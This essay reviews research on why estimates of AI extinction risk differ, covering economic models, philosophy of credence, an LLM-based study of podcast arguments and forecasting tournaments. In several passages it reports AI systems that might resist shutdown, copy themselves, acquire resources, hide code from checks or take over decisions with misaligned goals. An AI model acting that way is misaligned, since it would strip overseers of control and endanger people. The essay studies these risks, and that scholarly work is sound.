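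| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | It also halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | It also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The rows show different preferences, and the columns show different effects of AI. Take two people with a risk aversion of 2 who both put the risk at 20%. One thinks AI would only raise growth to 10%, so the highest risk she would accept is 4.9%. The other thinks it would also halve the death rate, so he would accept up to 29%. They have the same values and the same p(doom), but she would oppose building AI and he would support it because they disagree about its medical benefits.

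Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the risk a person finds acceptable. Jones calculates the effect for someone with a risk aversion of 2 who expects unlimited consumption. If AI does not change the death rate, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of later generations count for much more.

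Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He recognises that many people would find the first much worse, and they would set a lower limit on acceptable risk than he does. His comparison also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### How the value of life changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main example, AI takes over the running of the economy and raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a risk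 aversion of 2.

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones gets an acceptable risk of 4.9%, several thousand times Growiec and Prettner's 0.001%. Much of the gap seems to come from how the two models value being alive. Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, whatever the risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results can be reproduced by assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much, so the 0.001% is a poor guide to what a cautious person would accept. In both models, though, acceptable risk falls steeply as risk aversion rises.

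Growiec and Prettner also show why the same p(doom) can come with very different benefits. They split p(doom) into four questions: whether AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives, whether it takes over decision-making, whether its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start, and whether initially aligned goals later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct. Someone who answers 50% to all four has a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, thinks a takeover 80% likely, and answers 10% to the other two questions has a similar p(doom) of 15%. But the first person sees only a 6% chance of a takeover that goes well and makes everyone vastly richer, while the second sees a 65% chance and so has much more to lose from giving up AI.

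A person with a high threshold may still take catastrophe seriously. The planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% risk rather than do without AI. But if AI were coming anyway, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would make up the loss in about seven years. Similarly, Carla could oppose a delay and still want governments to spend enormous sums on safety research.

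### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence made it possible to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, raises their life expectancy if

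(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. As with Jones, a belief about medicine has a large effect on how much risk is acceptable.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. About 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. If an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, his equations imply that the first year's wait has to cut this risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is the action threshold for a one-year delay. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year's cut is about two points, just over the threshold, and the best delay is about eight months. If safety research makes no progress, as Eve believes, the best choice is to launch immediately,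 even at a risk of 95%.

These results assume that a year of life centuries from now is as valuable as next year. If the risk is 50% and safety research is making no progress, discounting future years by 3% annually changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 50%, and agree about everything else superintelligence would bring, but want opposite policies because one cares less about the distant future.

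How much a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe also depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore leans towards moving quickly until AGI is available, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully. A person who agreed could oppose a pause today and campaign for one later without changing her values. Bostrom also says a pause might backfire by shifting development to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or by letting computing power accumulate so that progress is more explosive once the pause ends. If these effects are large enough, the delay makes a catastrophe more likely.

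Bostrom's results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Someone who thinks extinction would also be a loss because billions of people would never be born has a larger L, and so usually a lower threshold. In the earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

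Thresholds should also vary among people alive today. Bostrom argues that those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He adds that their stated preferences may not follow this pattern. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, or because she thinks AI is more dangerous than other people do. Someone who knew only her preferred date couldn't tell which reason she had.

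### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal a credence

The same problem arises with Ann and Dan. Ann expects the delay to cut the risk by 5 percentage points and thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the delay. Dan expects a cut of only 0.5 percentage points but thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad. Both therefore expect the delay to prevent five times as much harm as it causes (0.05 × 100 for Ann, 0.005 × 1,000 for Dan). If the delay became more harmful, both would support it until its harm reached five times the current level. An observer couldn't tell from their decisions about the delay that their estimates of the risk reduction differ by a factor of ten.

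In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that measuring a person's beliefs by her choices requires measuring her values too. His solution starts with something she doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. Suppose she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize on heads or on tails. Then her credence in heads must be one half. Ramsey used such gambles to measure how much she values different prizes, then used those values to measure her other credences.

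This works with a coin because the way it lands doesn't change what the prizes are worth, whereas extinction would make a cash prize worthless. A woman who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die next year would still pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1,000 if they do. An observer who inferred her credence from what she would pay would wrongly conclude that it is zero.

The statistician Leonard Savage ran into a similar difficulty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that a person's choices reveal a single set of credences if those choices are consistent in certain ways. But his result assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann sent him a counterexample. A man loves his wife, who needs an operation and has an even chance of surviving it. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because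 money would mean little to him if she died. His bets make it look as if he thinks she will probably live. Savage replied that one could imagine the wife dying and still returning to her husband in good health. The equivalent for AI would be to imagine that everyone dies but can still spend their winnings, and it is hard to see how anyone's actual choices could show what they think of that.

Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility. In the standard theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected value. To find it, she multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world, p(s), by the value of the option's outcome in that state, u(s), and adds up the results. But now suppose we replace p(s) with some other probability q(s), and replace u(s) with u(s) × p(s) / q(s). Every product stays the same:

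q(s) × u(s) × p(s) / q(s) = p(s) × u(s)

So every choice stays the same too. Unless we know something else about a person's values, we can explain her behaviour with almost any credence, as long as we don't turn a possible event into an impossible one or the reverse. Extra information can help us identify her credence, such as how much she would pay to prevent an extinction whose probability everyone knows.

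Behaviour that seems to reveal someone's beliefs or preferences is therefore often ambiguous. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which makes sense for someone who expects to die, but also for someone who expects AI to make everyone rich. The head of an AI company who says p(doom) is 20% and keeps building may, like Carla, think the benefits are worth the risk or, like Eve, think stopping would achieve nothing because a competitor would build the same thing. He may also not believe the 20%. Growiec and Prettner suggest that such people may have unusually little aversion to existential risk, or may feel that competition leaves them no choice, and their behaviour is consistent with both.

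### Reporting a probability and accepting a hypothesis

An alternative is to ask people for their credences directly. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether an expert can answer such questions without also expressing values.

In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that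 level of certainty was enough.

Claims that an AI system is safe raise the same issue. Ann and Carla could study the same test results and both conclude that there is a 2% chance of disaster. Carla might then call the system safe and Ann might refuse to. They would disagree about how much risk the word "safe" allows, although they would seem to disagree about the system.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Suppose someone asks a scientist whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The batch might go to children or to animals, and no single answer would suit both uses, since we should want to be surer before giving it to children. If she reports a probability instead, each user can apply their own standard. Similarly, a forecaster could report that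 the risk is 20% without a delay and 15% with one. Ann and Carla could both believe her and make opposite decisions.

Rudner had already answered this suggestion in his 1953 essay. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. To do so, she must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough, so she still makes a value judgement, only at an earlier step.

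One reply to Rudner is that having a credence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. A woman with a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe is simply that confident, and she doesn't first have to decide whether she has enough evidence that 0.2 is correct. This seems right about the credence itself, but Rudner's point has more force when she publishes a number. She has to decide how long to study the question first, which arguments to trust, and whether to give a single figure or a range. Many people have only a vague feeling about AI risk, which would fit 5% about as well as 20%. One of them may say 20% because she thinks false reassurance would be much worse than a false alarm, while another who is equally unsure may say 5% because she worries more about needless panic.

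## What the two sides' stated arguments show

People who give a p(doom) in public usually argue for it too. If the two sides' arguments conflict mainly over what AI will do, that suggests the dispute turns on beliefs, whereas conflict mainly over what would be good or bad suggests it turns on preferences. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to find where the arguments conflict in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many of the best-known people in AI. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

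### Facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions

Koçak and colleagues sort premises, the claims that support a conclusion, into five types:

- Factual premises are about what is or was the case. Example: companies train AI on computers with internet access.
- Forecasts are about what will happen, with no explanation of why. Example: superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- Causal premises are about what produces or prevents something. Example: a personal AI assistant will stop other AI systems from manipulating its owner.
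- Evaluative premises are about what is good, bad or worth doing. Example: it is desirable for people to move from worse jobs to better ones.
- Definitional premises are about what a word means or what counts as an instance of it. Example: a true connection is one in which a person feels understood.

Disagreements over facts, forecasts and causes are disagreements in belief, but evidence settles them in different ways. Measurement can often settle a dispute over a present fact. On the podcast, the economist Paul Krugman denied that robots were taking all our jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee thought software could already replace many routine office workers. Employment figures would help with both claims. People who disagree over a forecast may have to wait for the outcome, but waiting doesn't help settle a dispute over extinction. Researchers can test some causal claims, such as LeCun's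 claim that better systems are also more controllable, on today's AI systems, though the results may not hold for far more capable ones.

Causal claims also matter most directly for policy. Eve opposes the delay because she thinks it wouldn't cut the risk, which is a causal belief. But forecasts and causal claims are hard to separate, because a forecast such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually" becomes a causal argument as soon as the speaker explains why.

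### From interviews to root disagreements

The models first summarised what each guest claimed about AI's risks and effects. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, chose one version or combined the two. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but had not stated. Yampolskiy, for instance, argued that guaranteeing the safety of superintelligence would be like keeping an enormously complex program free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one such premise.

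Two doctoral students checked this stage on 30 of the summaries. They extracted the arguments themselves, then reviewed the models' versions and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. In an earlier round on the same summaries, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. The students worked from summaries written by models, so this check would not have caught interview points that the summaries omitted.

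The models found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as incompatible, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions. Many of the speakers in these pairs had never debated each other.

The models then looked for divergences, points where two arguments are incompatible. A divergence is derivative if settling another divergence would remove it, and a root otherwise. If two people disagree about whether to build a wall because they disagree about whether a river will flood, the disagreement about the flood is the root and the one about the wall is derivative.

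Some types of premise are much more common than others, so they offer more opportunities for disagreement. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the roots with a base rate, its share of all the premises in the two arguments. These are the results for existential risk:

| Type | Share of roots | Base rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
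| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Root disagreements about facts are only half as common as expected from the base rate, probably because speakers often cite undisputed facts and then disagree about what follows from them.

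The 7,526 pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. The intervals allow for this by resampling the conclusions, but they are probably still a little too narrow because they don't allow for one speaker having contributed several conclusions. The students checked only the extraction of arguments. For the later steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. DeepSeek and Claude both found the same conflict in 74% of cases, and both matched the final label of root or derivative in about 72%.

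That label strongly affects the result on values. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for all divergences as well as for roots, but this isn't quite true for values. Evaluative divergences make up 16.0% of all divergences, almost exactly their base rate of 16.6%. They look rare among the roots because the models classified many of them as derivative. In Stevenson's terms, these would be disagreements in attitude that rest on disagreements in belief, like the dispute over the wall. If those labels are right, they are good evidence for the belief reading. But the labels are guesses about how the speakers would react if another point were settled, and nobody checked them with the speakers.

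### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? This is a forecast. LeCun expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and to add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that go on learning, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
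- Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? This is a causal question. LeCun thinks they can, because many groups will be building AI at the same time. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.
- Does the history of technology apply? The models label this one factual. LeCun points out that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy thinks that this pattern is no guide to mistakes from which nobody can recover.

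The models treat the other four divergences as consequences of the first. Those four include whether improving AI makes it safer, as decades of refinement did for jet engines, and whether developers can guarantee that a system will obey. These disagreements might not disappear even if the two men agreed that progress will be gradual. Yampolskiy also argues that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code where no check could reach them, which would be a problem however fast AI progresses.

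Koçak and colleagues observe that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. But neither man's extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, so the models had no values to compare. The two may also differ in how much safety they demand. LeCun compares AI to a technology that engineers made safer over decades, while Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that never fails. Someone could accept all of LeCun's forecasts and still think "safer than before" is not safe enough, much as Ann and Carla differed over the word "safe".

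### Jobs and companionship

Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other debates, about AI's effect on jobs and about its effect on human relationships.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Causal roots | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual roots | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
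| Definitional roots | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

The jobs debate is mostly about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did, but the disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio mixes beliefs with values. Altman thinks AI will eliminate some jobs, improve others and create new ones, and that the change is no cause for concern. Dalio thinks automation is good on average but that governments should treat its effects as an emergency. The models identified four roots of this disagreement. Two are causal: whether the gains will spread widely or go to a few, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. The other two are evaluative: whether the change is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether harm to many people justifies urgent action when the average person gains.

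Evidence about wages and employment could settle the causal part of this dispute without settling the part about values. However, both root disagreements about values depend on premises that the models supplied and Dalio never stated, so we should be cautious about attributing those values to him.

In the debate about relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, reports that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her figures. He disagrees with her only about values, because he thinks human company is better and that replacing it with AI is undesirable.

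This result suggests that the method can detect conflicts of value, and that the low share for existential risk isn't just a failure to detect them. But the relationships debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Its share of evaluative roots is 4 points above the base rate, with an interval from −8.8 to +17.2, so the excess could be due to chance.

### Where values could be hiding

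Speakers often don't mention their values, so someone analyzing what they say could mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises they found were unstated. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts reached a similar conclusion about their own disagreement after months of discussion.

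The first reply is limited because the models add a value only when an argument seems to need one. The conclusion that AI will remain under control can follow from premises about technology alone, but the conclusion that governments should halt AI development also needs a premise about what is worth giving up to avoid the risk. The models found values in Dalio's argument, whose conclusion was about what to do, and none in LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, whose conclusions were about how manageable the risk is.

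Most of the conclusions in the existential-risk comparison are like LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. Koçak and colleagues group the causal arguments under five questions: how quickly AI could become decisively powerful, whether people can engineer its motives and control it, whether the danger is AI or human misuse, whether AI will protect humanity or succeed it, and whether precaution is premature or overdue. Only the last question is directly about action, and it covers 32 of the 216 arguments in their catalogue. Only one of the 32 lines of pessimistic argument holds that survival requires halting AI development, and one speaker makes it.

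Conclusions about policy often belong to another topic, regulation and governance. The models assigned 157 conclusions to that topic, but Koçak and colleagues did not compare the two sides on it. If two people argue only about how large a risk is, most of their disagreements will be about causes and forecasts. We can therefore learn a lot from the study about why people's p(doom) figures differ, but much less about whether they would want the same policy if their figures matched.

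The catalogue does show some differences in values. One optimistic speaker argues that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen, because AI could go on to do something interesting in the universe. Three speakers see nothing inherently threatening in a future that belongs to people, machines or hybrids of the two. Two pessimistic speakers fear the loss of all conscious life, which they think would destroy everything of value. These speakers disagree partly about which futures count as doom, so more facts about AI might not resolve their disagreement.

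Koçak, Puranam and Truong claimed in the abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* that neither the debate over existential risk nor the one over jobs involves "significant disagreements on moral values". The September 2026 version is more cautious and attributes the disagreements "primarily" to differing views on causes and forecasts, which fits the figures better.

Even a perfect analysis of people's arguments would not show why they make them. Koçak and colleagues state that the reasons a speaker gives may not be the ones that led to the opinion. They also found that guests who lead companies were more likely than academics to reach optimistic conclusions. The company leaders may know more about the technology, or they may have found reasons for a conclusion that suits them. Optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premise types once the analysis controlled for topic,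 so the form of an argument can't be used to infer the speaker's motive.

### When the two camps compare their own views

Two groups with opposing views have tried to work out where they disagree. One wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The other, Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI as a controllable tool. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes what they agree on.

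Their longer-term forecasts are far apart. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The main reason is that the *AI 2027* authors think progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world feedback will hold it back. This causal disagreement matches the pattern in the podcast.

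All five nonetheless support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping current AI systems away from autonomous control of critical infrastructure. These policies are much less disruptive than a halt, so even someone who expects them to cut the risk only slightly can favour them. Their joint list doesn't include slowing or halting development, the policies on which their different forecasts would matter most.

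In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also trace the dispute to different causal understandings of how technology affects society. But they report wide disagreement about things people can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. The small share of factual roots in the podcast study seems to conflict with this, but podcast guests may not go into that much detail, and factual roots still make up about a fifth of the total for existential risk.

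Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the two camps don't agree on their cruxes. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers self-improving AI central. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. For the same reason, they think a sudden breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Alexander might therefore see a result as decisive while they see it as irrelevant. Without agreement on the cruxes, there may also be no neutral way to decide which of two disagreements is more fundamental.

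*PRISM* (2025), a proposed framework for AI alignment, gives values a larger role, attributing the conflict between people who want to accelerate AI, people who fear extinction and people who care most about present harms to their different priorities, such as survival, empathy or the far future. The framework is conceptual and isn't based on a body of arguments, so it is weak evidence against the podcast study. It may still describe the people focused on present harms fairly well. The roboticist Sergey Levine argued on the podcast that the risks today come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI that is too capable. The models classified him as an optimist about existential risk, although he is worried about AI. His disagreement with someone who fears extinction could be partly about which harms deserve attention first, but it is also about how likely extinction is.

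## How far factual questions close the gap between forecasters

The podcast speakers disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, so facts might settle much of their dispute. One way to test this is to bring together people with very different estimates, let them argue, and ask which discoveries would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought such people together twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Some readers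 suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the case for worrying about AI, and the institute designed a second, smaller study partly to check this.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second study, which ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

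Everyone estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that would keep annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read introductions to AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant met an opponent by video, summarised the opponent's view and looked for questions that might explain their disagreement.

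Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the recent release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which is a different event. So the sceptics' arguments may have had even less effect than the medians suggest.

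Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other side's best arguments much as that side would have. The sceptics understood that aligning AI might be hard, and the concerned participants that killing every human might be hard.

### Measuring a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising ones into precise questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on most of these questions and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer were yes.

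Take a woman who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous behaviour by 2030, and that the risk would be 28% if it did. Her figure for the case in which it doesn't follows from these, because the two cases have to average out to 20%:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

Learning the answer would therefore raise her estimate by 8 percentage points or lower it by about 4.

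The study's first measure, value of information, is how much of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe the answer would remove on average. The published figures match a standard formula in which H measures uncertainty. H is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 10, the woman's uncertainty is 0.217 now. It would be 0.258 after a yes and 0.189 after a no, for a probability-weighted average of 0.213. The value of information is her present uncertainty minus that average, about 0.0045, or 2% of her present uncertainty. The value is small even though the answer could move her by 8 points, because at either 28% or 15.7% she would still be very unsure whether the catastrophe was coming. Only a perfectly reliable prophecy would remove all of her uncertainty, and Rosenberg and colleagues use the value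 of such a prophecy as the maximum.

A question has no value of information if the answer would leave the forecaster's estimate unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's data and code for the study include an example of a participant whose estimate was 3%. The participant saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people by 2030, but would have stayed at 3% whether or not it happened.

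The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be once they learn the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree about the risk because the first thinks such growth has a 1% chance and the second thinks it has a 44% chance. Once they find out in 2030, they will nearly agree about the catastrophe whatever the answer is, so learning it would remove 99% of their disagreement. The value of discrimination is negative when learning the answer would on average push two people further apart.

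### Why one of the best cruxes closes only 5% of the gap

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the strongest for bringing the groups together was about dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

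Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts in the last row into a single probability of 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement they used, the reduction is 5.35%.

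Blake and Yael would move further apart if evaluators found the capabilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. They expect to move closer only because both think a negative answer is more likely, and that answer would reassure Yael. The same is broadly true of the groups. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23% after a negative answer. The median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% after a positive answer, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

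In the economic growth example, the two people agree about what each answer would mean but disagree about which answer to expect. By contrast, Blake's and Yael's forecasts of what evaluators will find differ by a factor of about two, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 100 whatever the evaluators find.

The other cruxes show the same pattern. No single event, not even AI systems killing large numbers of people on two separate occasions, would take the median sceptic above about 1.5%. No single event would take the median concerned participant below 2%. The researchers didn't ask how estimates would change if several surprising events occurred together, and they may have missed a better question. Consistency also limits how far anyone can expect to move, because a person's possible future estimates have to average out to her present one. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently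 think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher.

The median also hides large differences between pairs. The answer to the dangerous-capability question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic with a p(doom) of 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant with a p(doom) of 30%. For some other pairs, it would make no difference or widen the disagreement.

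The participants were all forecasting the same event, so the whole gap between their estimates is a difference in belief, and the other 95% shouldn't be attributed to values. The 5% is how much they expected the gap to narrow from learning one fact by 2030, seven decades before the forecast period ends. It can be this small even when the disagreement is entirely about facts, because those facts may not be settled soon.

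### Why the two sides wanted different evidence

The table lists the questions whose answers would have been most informative to each group. Each percentage is the share of the median participant's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
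| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become confident that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

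A solution to alignment shows the difference most clearly. Both groups gave it a 5% chance by 2030. If it happened, the median concerned participant's p(doom) would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics already thought extinction unlikely because they doubted that AI would want to kill everyone, or that it could do so by 2100. They also had little reason to trust the result, since experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether alignment had been solved.

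Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who shared its views would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly took a change of mind as a sign of strong new evidence, though group loyalty could produce the same answers. Each side trusted its own experts much more than the other's. One sceptic said the alignment researchers hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they later changed their minds.

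The question about alignment researchers was the most divisive on the list. Participants thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates. If they didn't, the concerned participants would become slightly more worried and most sceptics wouldn't change their minds. The median pair could therefore expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%.

The two sides also disagreed about some facts that had little to do with the risk. The median concerned participant thought there was an 80% chance that the United States would require tests of AI systems before release by 2030, while the median sceptic put it at 10%. But learning whether this would happen wouldn't have changed either median participant's risk estimate. The wages of fifty years earlier were similarly irrelevant to the dispute between Stevenson's union and company.

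The two groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. But participants were split on how such growth would affect the risk of a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, because AI that powerful would be dangerous. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because people would have to control AI fairly well to get so much use out of it. The other four thought it would make no difference. So even if one group proved completely right about growth, that might not settle the disagreement about risk.

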